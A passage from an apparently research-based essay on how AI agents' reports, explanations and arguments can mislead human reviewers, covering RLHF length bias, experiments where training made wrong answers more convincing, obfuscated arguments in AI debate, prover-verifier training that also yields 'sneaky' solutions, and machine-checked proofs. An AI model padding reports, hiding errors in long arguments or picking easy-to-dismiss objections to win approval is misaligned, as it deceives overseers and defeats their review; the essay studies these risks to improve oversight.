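Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. But when a wrong answer came with both an explanation and sources, most of the benefit of the sources disappeared. Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65% of people would have asked a follow-up question if there was no explanation, but only 28% if there was one.

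The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and the researchers picked three at random for each answer. An agent that chose its own sources could leave out any that contradicted its answer.

An explanation can also reveal an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Most people still accepted the wrong answer, even though the explanation was a single paragraph and the arithmetic was easy.

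Other research has found a clearer benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers when it explained them, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answers. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check the explanation against the text. A reader with no sources can't do that for a question about how much water the lungs contain, and can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. An engineer can check some parts of an agent's report against the code, but not a claim about how customers will use the software.

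### Short, long and two-sided explanations

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch errors best in answers of a particular length. They asked 24 professionals, from fields such as finance and healthcare, to judge a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems. The researchers had planted an error in each of seven answers. Participants caught about 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

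This is weak evidence for a medium length. The plausible ranges overlap (13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long). Each problem came with only one answer, so each length had only two or three wrong answers on average, and the medium ones may have had more obvious errors. The longest answer had 150 words, about half as many as a typical reply in the 2026 persuasion experiments. The researchers also put every error in the final conclusion, after sound reasoning. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning, but that check wouldn't reveal a false assumption at the start.

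*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of them could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

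| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Argument for it | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept right and wrong answers alike, and only two-sided explanations help people tell them apart. The table only partly supports this. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, which is an improvement. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this measure, people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47%, and those who saw two-sided explanations did best, at 41%.

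The groups were also small. Each judged about 100 wrong answers, so a gap as large as 54% versus 47% would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if two-sided explanations made no difference. The idea is still promising for reviewers, because a list of objections saves the engineer from thinking of them all herself. But if the agent writes the objections and is trying to get her approval, it can choose ones that are easy to dismiss.

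### Revealing what the AI is trying to do

Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure makes people harder to persuade. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that was given the fact-based instruction from the 2025 experiments and argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group saw the label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive aim.

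Opinions shifted by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the card. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Those who saw the card reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

Costello and colleagues got a different result when they told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They estimated a probability of at least 97% that the AI kept half or more of its effect when participants were warned. The results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card revealed an attempt to conceal as well as to persuade. Another possible reason is that evidence against a conspiracy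 theory is still good evidence whatever the presenter's motive, while a one-sided case for a policy looks weaker once people know it is one-sided. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card's contents together, so they can't say which part mattered. They also warn that the card's effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

A smaller shift in opinion also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because participants who trusted everything the chatbot wrote half as much would have shifted as little as those who picked out its weak arguments. If the engineer learned that an agent's developer had trained it to win approvals and became equally suspicious of all its reports, she would reject more sound changes as well as more faulty ones. To do better, she would need to know how the agent chooses what to report, as the reviewer does in models of persuasion.

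### From the public to trained reviewers

Most of these participants were members of the public who earned a few dollars for an unfamiliar task and were not responsible for the outcome. Many had little knowledge they could use to challenge the AI. On the multiple-choice questions, participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

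Experts doing their own work may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks that matched their real work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the AI's advice properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes automation bias as varying with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

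But expertise doesn't remove the problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology physicians, who are much closer to the engineer's position. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its citations and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's help led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

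Doctors were much less likely to keep a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. Sources made Kim and colleagues' participants less likely to accept wrong answers, but here a source that seemed to support a wrong answer may have made experts more likely to accept it. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how well the citations supported the answers, so some wrong answers may have been plausible enough that doctors would have accepted them without a citation. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises other medical studies, which found that explanations made doctors agree more with an AI's diagnoses and that visual explanations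 did not undo the harm from biased advice.

Knowledge of the particular problem may matter more than general training. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they already knew the solution to a problem judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 62% when they saw arguments for and against it. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged 47% correctly when they saw only the answer, and 64% when they saw the arguments. The first comparison involves very few people. If the pattern is real, extra material helps reviewers who can't quite solve the problem themselves, but may distract those who already know the solution.

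The persuasion results are harder to apply to an engineer, because she can run the code and may read a report without discussing it with the agent. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The engineer also has to make a yes-or-no decision. If she approves a change when her estimate is above 50%, raising that estimate by ten points changes her decision if she starts at 45%, but not if she starts at 20% or 70%. An agent that adds claims to all its reports would therefore mostly gain approval for borderline changes.

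## Training on human approval

An AI agent can learn to overload its reviewers without anyone intending it if its training rewards whatever people approve of. Developers commonly adjust language models using people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters favour long or hard-to-check answers, the model will learn to write them.

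### From ratings to rewards

First, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of 1.4 points, for example, corresponds to an 80% chance. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the model strays far from its original version, because it might otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score highly.

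Suppose a rater compares an answer that makes three factual claims with one that makes 12, and each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. She has time to check three claims in each. If she finds an error in only one answer, she picks the other. Otherwise she picks the longer one, because it covers more. She has a 27% chance of finding an error in each answer, so she picks the longer one 80% of the time. If she checked every claim, she would find an error in the longer answer 72% of the time and pick it only 48% of the time.

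The reward model therefore learns to score the longer answer 1.4 points higher, when full checking would have put the shorter one slightly ahead.

Training on approvals and rejections could have the same effect. In the earlier example, a fiftieth item made the engineer stop checking, which raised her approvals from 60% to 100%. If a company used her approvals as the reward, an agent that randomly varied the length of its reports would score much higher on those with 50 items, and training would reinforce the longer reports.

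### Early evidence on length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from this kind of training came just from longer answers. They trained small language models on three sets of preferences: people's comparisons of answers to general questions, votes on a technical forum, and better and worse dialogue replies generated automatically. They then compared the scores of answers of similar length from before and after training, with length measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

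| Source of preferences | Average length before and after training | Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | Correlation between length and reward | Reward gain that remained at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 100 → 230 | 56% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Forum votes | 203 → 257 | 60% | 0.55 | 53% |
| Automatic | 59 → 94 | 63% | 0.67 | 27% |

People preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model learned to strongly favor longer answers. Singhal and colleagues found that the model had trouble learning from most of the pairs and was most confident about those where people had preferred the longer answer. The forum result may understate the effect, because those answers were already close to the maximum length.

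They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. In 56% to 64% of comparisons, AI judges standing in for people preferred the resulting answers to the original model's. Training with the real reward model gave almost the same result (58% to 63%). Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model worked less well in all three cases, so training on length must have changed something besides length, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

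### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Length is one of several features that win approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training also makes mistakes harder to catch. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The 35 who judged answers were experienced readers, and the ten who judged programs were students with Python experience.

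These evaluators only judged the results. The rewards used in training came instead from earlier, untimed human judgements of similar arguments, from votes on Chatbot Arena (a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models), or, for programs, from two simple tests. The tests imitated those of evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

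| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model's training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training.

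The trained programs were also harder to read. Their logic was more tangled, and they had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that let a reader check a program part by part. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but all of the evaluator's own tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator found its error quickly because the code was clearly organised.

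The experiment had serious flaws, however. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passages. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding correct. When the critics supplied the full passages and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the version with Arena votes and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also note that a tight limit on output length in the programming task may have encouraged dense code, which would be an alternative explanation for the poor readability.

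The results of Wen and colleagues are therefore better evidence of what happens when wrong answers earn the same reward as right ones than of what ordinary training does. When they rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The approvals of an engineer with twenty minutes to review thirty files fall between these two cases. They would teach an agent to fix the faults she can find, but where she can't find the faults, they would reward it only for making the work look right.

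### Correcting rewards and leaderboards

A reward model may have learned little beyond a preference for longer answers, so correcting for length can leave it poor at predicting human choices. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the human comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the link between length and reward disappeared, but the reward model then predicted people's choices only 53% of the time. The same correction worked well on the forum data, where answers became shorter than before training and the AI judges preferred them to answers from uncorrected training 57% of the time. Penalising length directly often stopped the training from improving the reward at all.

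Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, favouring concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older model picked the correct solution to a school maths problem 84% of the time when it was the wordier of two, but only 50% of the time when it was the more concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was wordy (56% to 71%). Removing the length signal made three of them considerably more accurate when the correct solution was wordy, with almost no loss when it was concise. The older model fell below 50% in both cases, which suggests it had relied mainly on length.

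Correcting for length can also push training towards other superficial features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several such features, so suppressing one shifts the pressure to the rest. An agent that can't gain reward by writing more might gain it by agreeing with the reviewer. Replacing general preferences with a checklist doesn't necessarily help either. In an experiment the paper cites, 90% of the marks were for criteria that required something to be present, and longer answers met more of these criteria.

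Answers don't have to get longer during training, though. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a reward based on how accurately another model can reconstruct the original instruction from an answer, so off-topic padding lowers the score. Training with this reward improved performance without making answers longer. Developers can also reward solutions that are easy to check, so they don't have to decide how long an answer should be.

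Leaderboards face the same problem as reward models, because they rank AI systems by people's votes. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a correction that treats length almost as if it were another competitor. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the formula for predicting a vote includes the two models' strengths and also the relative difference in length,

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

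A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Length influenced votes about eight times as much as the next most important feature, the number of lists. Correcting for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

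These corrections change the rankings but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still teaches its model to write at length. Leaderboards can also encourage developers to train for votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators criticised Meta in April 2025 for not making clear that the version of Llama 4 it had entered was customised for human preference.

### Whether raters still favour length

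People's preference for longer answers seems to have lasted. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the influence of style on votes was fairly stable in data through July 2025. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, and used an AI model to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. With accuracy, formatting and the model that wrote the answer held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer, or roughly three times as long, won 60% of the time. Only 9% of users preferred shorter answers. An answer with a perfect accuracy score beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time, although an answer that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 in 73% of cases.

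Not every dataset shows such a strong preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest length bias in the human preferences it examined, and finds that length alone can't reliably separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

Length can sway expert reviewers too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers chose between two legal documents that an AI model had written to different standards of quality. The better document was almost always longer. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They had preferred the better document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

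If length helped the better document before the change exactly as much as it hurt that document afterwards, length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, and other differences account for the remaining 7.0. Yang and colleagues don't call the whole effect a bias, because the rewritten documents may also have contained more useful analysis.

Researchers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, and many of these judges also favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates padding from completeness by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. At least three of its five AI judges preferred the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the originals.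 These four judges nearly always chose a complete answer over a truncated one, so even those swayed by filler could recognise missing content.

### When longer answers are better

Raters may have good reason to prefer longer answers. A legal memo that covers an unusual exception is longer than one that misses it, and someone who asks a chatbot for an explanation may want more detail. In the lawyers' original comparisons, always picking the longer document would have identified the better one 99% of the time. The lawyers identified it 67% of the time, so they would have done better to rely more on length.

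The same rule would have been wrong every time once the researchers rewrote the weaker documents. Training can weaken the link between length and quality in a similar way, because it rewards longer answers whether or not the extra text adds anything. A rater who trusts length may therefore be right in the first round of comparisons but wrong in the tenth. Raters' preferences also depend on what they want from an answer. An Arena user looking for ideas can ignore the parts that don't help, but the engineer is responsible for every part of the change she approves. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were longer but tended to score worse on safety.

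To separate length from quality, a study has to hold the question, the author, the formatting and above all the content fixed. Two answers can be equally accurate while one covers twice as much, so controlling for accuracy isn't enough. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) therefore measures length separately from unique content, the share of one answer's meaning that the other doesn't cover. If everyone gets ten minutes, people reading the longer version have less time for each claim, so a study should also give some of them extra time in proportion to the length.

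To test whether length sways code reviewers, researchers could take changes they know to be sound or faulty and write a short and a long report on each, with the same facts in both. They would then assign the reports to engineers at random and count correct decisions instead of asking which report the engineers preferred. If the longer reports raised approval of sound and faulty changes alike, length would be swaying the engineers without helping them judge the changes. A third, longer version with additional relevant facts would show how much the added information helps.

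## Arguments too long to check

In most of the examples so far, a patient reader would eventually have found the fault, even in the last of 50 log files or in six tangled functions. But some arguments contain an error that nobody can feasibly find, including people who know it is there.

### One wrong step in 1,000

Suppose an agent rewrites the code that calculates customers' balances and argues that the new version always gives the same results as the old one. The argument has 1,000 short, clear steps, and the conclusion holds only if all of them are right. If one step is wrong and an engineer checks 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it. She would have to check 500 to have an even chance. She also learns very little from finding no errors in 20 steps. If she was 50% sure beforehand that the argument contained a wrong step, she would still be 49.5% sure afterward.

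Knowing that there is an error doesn't help her find it. If she runs both versions on last month's payments and the totals differ by a cent, one of the steps must be wrong. But the difference doesn't show which, so her chance of finding it with 20 checks is still 2%. She can reject the change because the totals differ, but if the agent said her totals were wrong, she couldn't settle the dispute by pointing to the wrong step.

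Number theory has an example of the same gap. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, 2^14 is 16,384 and the remainder is 4, so 15 can't be prime. The calculation proves that 15 has smaller factors but doesn't show that they are 3 and 5. A computer can run such tests on numbers hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers of that size in general.

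### Debaters who couldn't find the error

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate an answer while a person judges. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a software change. A critic claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the change's author traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one call to an outside library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

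This works only if the critic can find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many of them about physics problems. They had already blocked several tricks that let a dishonest debater win, such as making a vague claim and later choosing whichever meaning suited. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, their term for arguments containing a fatal error that is very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

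The debater starts with the answer it has to defend and picks a smaller claim that would support it. This claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends the smaller claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will be false, but the debater doesn't know which.

The honest debater often knew the answer was wrong from something unrelated to the opponent's argument, such as long experience with similar problems, and so couldn't tell which step was false. They could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong and that at least one was wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The judge can hardly tell the two kinds of argument apart by checking steps, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right.

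A judge who rejected every long argument that depends on all its steps would also reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each reached about 30 claims before it was half finished. A judge who was 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims would be only 74% sure that all of them were true.

The evidence consists of examples that people constructed by hand, without a measured success rate. It shows that obfuscation is possible in ordinary language, but not how often an AI system would use it. The value of obfuscation was less clear in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters already had easier tactics, such as drawing attention away from their weak points.

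It may be impossible to solve this problem by making the sender write out every step and having another AI system check them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI may become too long for the AI to feasibly write out once it is broken into steps a person can judge.

### Making the sender locate the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate between two AI systems. One, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, acts as the critic but only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the error.

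1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, which together imply a new figure for the earlier claim. The prover gains points in proportion to the gap between the two figures if it predicted the right direction, and loses them if it predicted the wrong one. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
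4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
5. Once a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the last points depend on how far the estimator's probability was from the person's verdict.

Suppose the prover divides the 1,000-step argument into ten groups of 100 steps, each of those into ten groups of ten, and each of those into single steps. Both systems know that one step is wrong, but not which. The estimator gives the whole argument a 0% probability of being correct, each group of 100 steps 90%, each group of ten 99% and each single step 99.9%. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in the middle rounds.

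At the end, the prover can challenge the 99.9% estimate for its chosen step as too low. The person finds the step right 99.9% of the time, which gains the prover 0.001 points. The other 0.1% of the time, the step is wrong and the prover loses 0.999 points. The prover's average gain is therefore zero, and the estimator has defeated the argument without finding the error.

If all 1,000 steps were right and the estimator gave the same probabilities, an honest prover would gain 0.001 points every time. This is so little above zero that the difference would barely be detectable in training.

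### Fragile and robust arguments

An honest prover therefore needs an argument that can survive a few mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number ρ. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then however those errors are linked, the conclusion must satisfy

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

If a conclusion depends on all of ten claims, ρ is 10, because even if each claim has only a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion will always be wrong if the errors fall so that exactly one claim is wrong each time. A conclusion about what most studies of a drug find can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies find that the drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

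An honest prover may lose if its argument is unstable, but a dishonest prover can't win on average even with an unstable argument, so the protocol defaults to rejection. For a software change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply enough tests to make the code's correctness likely even if any single test is doubtful.

The theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but the procedure in the proof can't be run because it requires the right answers in advance. Developers would have to find the estimator through training. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so the judge could still get a particular question wrong. The original proof also had an error in its definition of stability,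 which three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected. The revised paper appeared in July 2026.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then proposed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The critic can either choose a claim to dispute or show that the argument is too sensitive to single errors, in which case the prover loses. Their example is a claim that most published papers support some statistical assumption. The table applies the same reasoning to arguments that are wrong by the smallest possible margin.

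| Argument | False claims needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a false claim | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps are right | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 of 66 | 26% | 14 |

Under the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove a limit for every protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can obtain verdicts but can't use any structure behind them. If the best available argument has d levels, each with stability ρ, the number of questions such a protocol needs to find a false claim grows at least in proportion to ρ^d. Better protocols of this kind therefore can't make the 1,000-step argument practical to check. Both papers are mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and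 colleagues leave training experiments with language models to future work.

### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that people find easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). For comparison, they rewarded a model only for right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

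The researchers then alternated between training two models. A small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a larger prover learned to write solutions that would convince the verifier. The prover earned rewards for convincing solutions that were right when in its "helpful" role, and for convincing solutions that were wrong when in its "sneaky" role. Each new verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, which made it harder to fool.

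This training used no human judgements, yet people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and far more often correct. But they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suggest avoiding this loss by letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for the reader.

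The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Much smaller verifiers made training unstable, and verifiers as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to read, although different settings might have helped. In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge. The training therefore produces a model that is good at hiding errors as well.

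The method needs problems with known answers, which an engineer reviewing new code doesn't have. It also makes each step easier to follow but doesn't reduce their number, so it wouldn't improve her 2% chance of finding one error in 1,000 steps.

Later work has extended this idea. *Trust but Verify* (2026) applies provers and verifiers to selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer. Li and colleagues cite a large 2025 mathematics training project in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism.

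### Seventeen million lines

A mathematical proof is fragile, as defined in the table, because one wrong step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for claims that rest on such fragile arguments and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. A machine-checkable proof is a certificate, because a reviewer can rely on the conclusion without reading the argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the basic rules of logic.

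On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

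A person reading the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis at ten seconds a line would need about 24 working years to finish. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checking program accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A second, independently written program took 28 minutes on 80 threads. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

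Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 99% fewer than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted this version too, and that it proves exactly the same statements. The shorter proof is easier to study, but it added little to anyone's confidence in the result because the original had already passed.

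A certificate doesn't explain why a result is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in conventional mathematical language, but it leaves 13 of the intermediate claims unproved. Mathematicians can rely on the result now, but they still have to understand the new ideas to use them elsewhere.

### What people still had to read

The machine checked that the proof leads to a particular formal statement. People had to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes a complex number s, and in ordinary notation it amounts to:

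If ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain everything the proof is meant to establish. Readers also had to trust the definitions of symbols such as ζ, which come from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that experts review. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adapted the statement to suit the proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used an exact copy of the official Mathlib.

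The axioms also needed checking, because a proof that assumed the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom would be logically valid. Sutherland found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The checking programs can themselves have bugs, and AI systems found several during 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one response, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. A fault in the software that runs the checker could still cause a mistake, so the Lean community also used checkers written in different languages. Breitner, who supervised Claude's work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

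The formal statement is not always so short. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because the proof checker will accept a proof of it, while no valid proof of a false statement exists.

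An AI system has also proved a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. To confirm that the system proved the right theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He also found that about 38 of the 290 Lean files accompanying OpenAI's 722 manuscripts didn't state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that every file covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code did.

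### Why most reviewed work has no certificate

Formal proof used to take experts years, but the effort required has fallen quickly. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. For most other work, the harder problem is stating precisely what a machine should prove.

Software can have certificates for some of its properties. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gibibyte returns the original. The proof covers every such input, which no set of tests could do. But a program that left all data unchanged would have the same property without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover speed or memory use. Similarly, the engineer could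 ask for a proof that transfers never create or destroy money, but a payments system that refused every transfer would satisfy that requirement.

Other questions about the change, such as whether customers will understand a new error message, have no formal statement. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent carrying out a social science project. The agent has to make many choices with several reasonable options, and nobody thought to write down some of the requirements. A machine could check its arithmetic, but people would have to judge whether it chose a sensible comparison or searched hundreds of subgroups for a surprising result.

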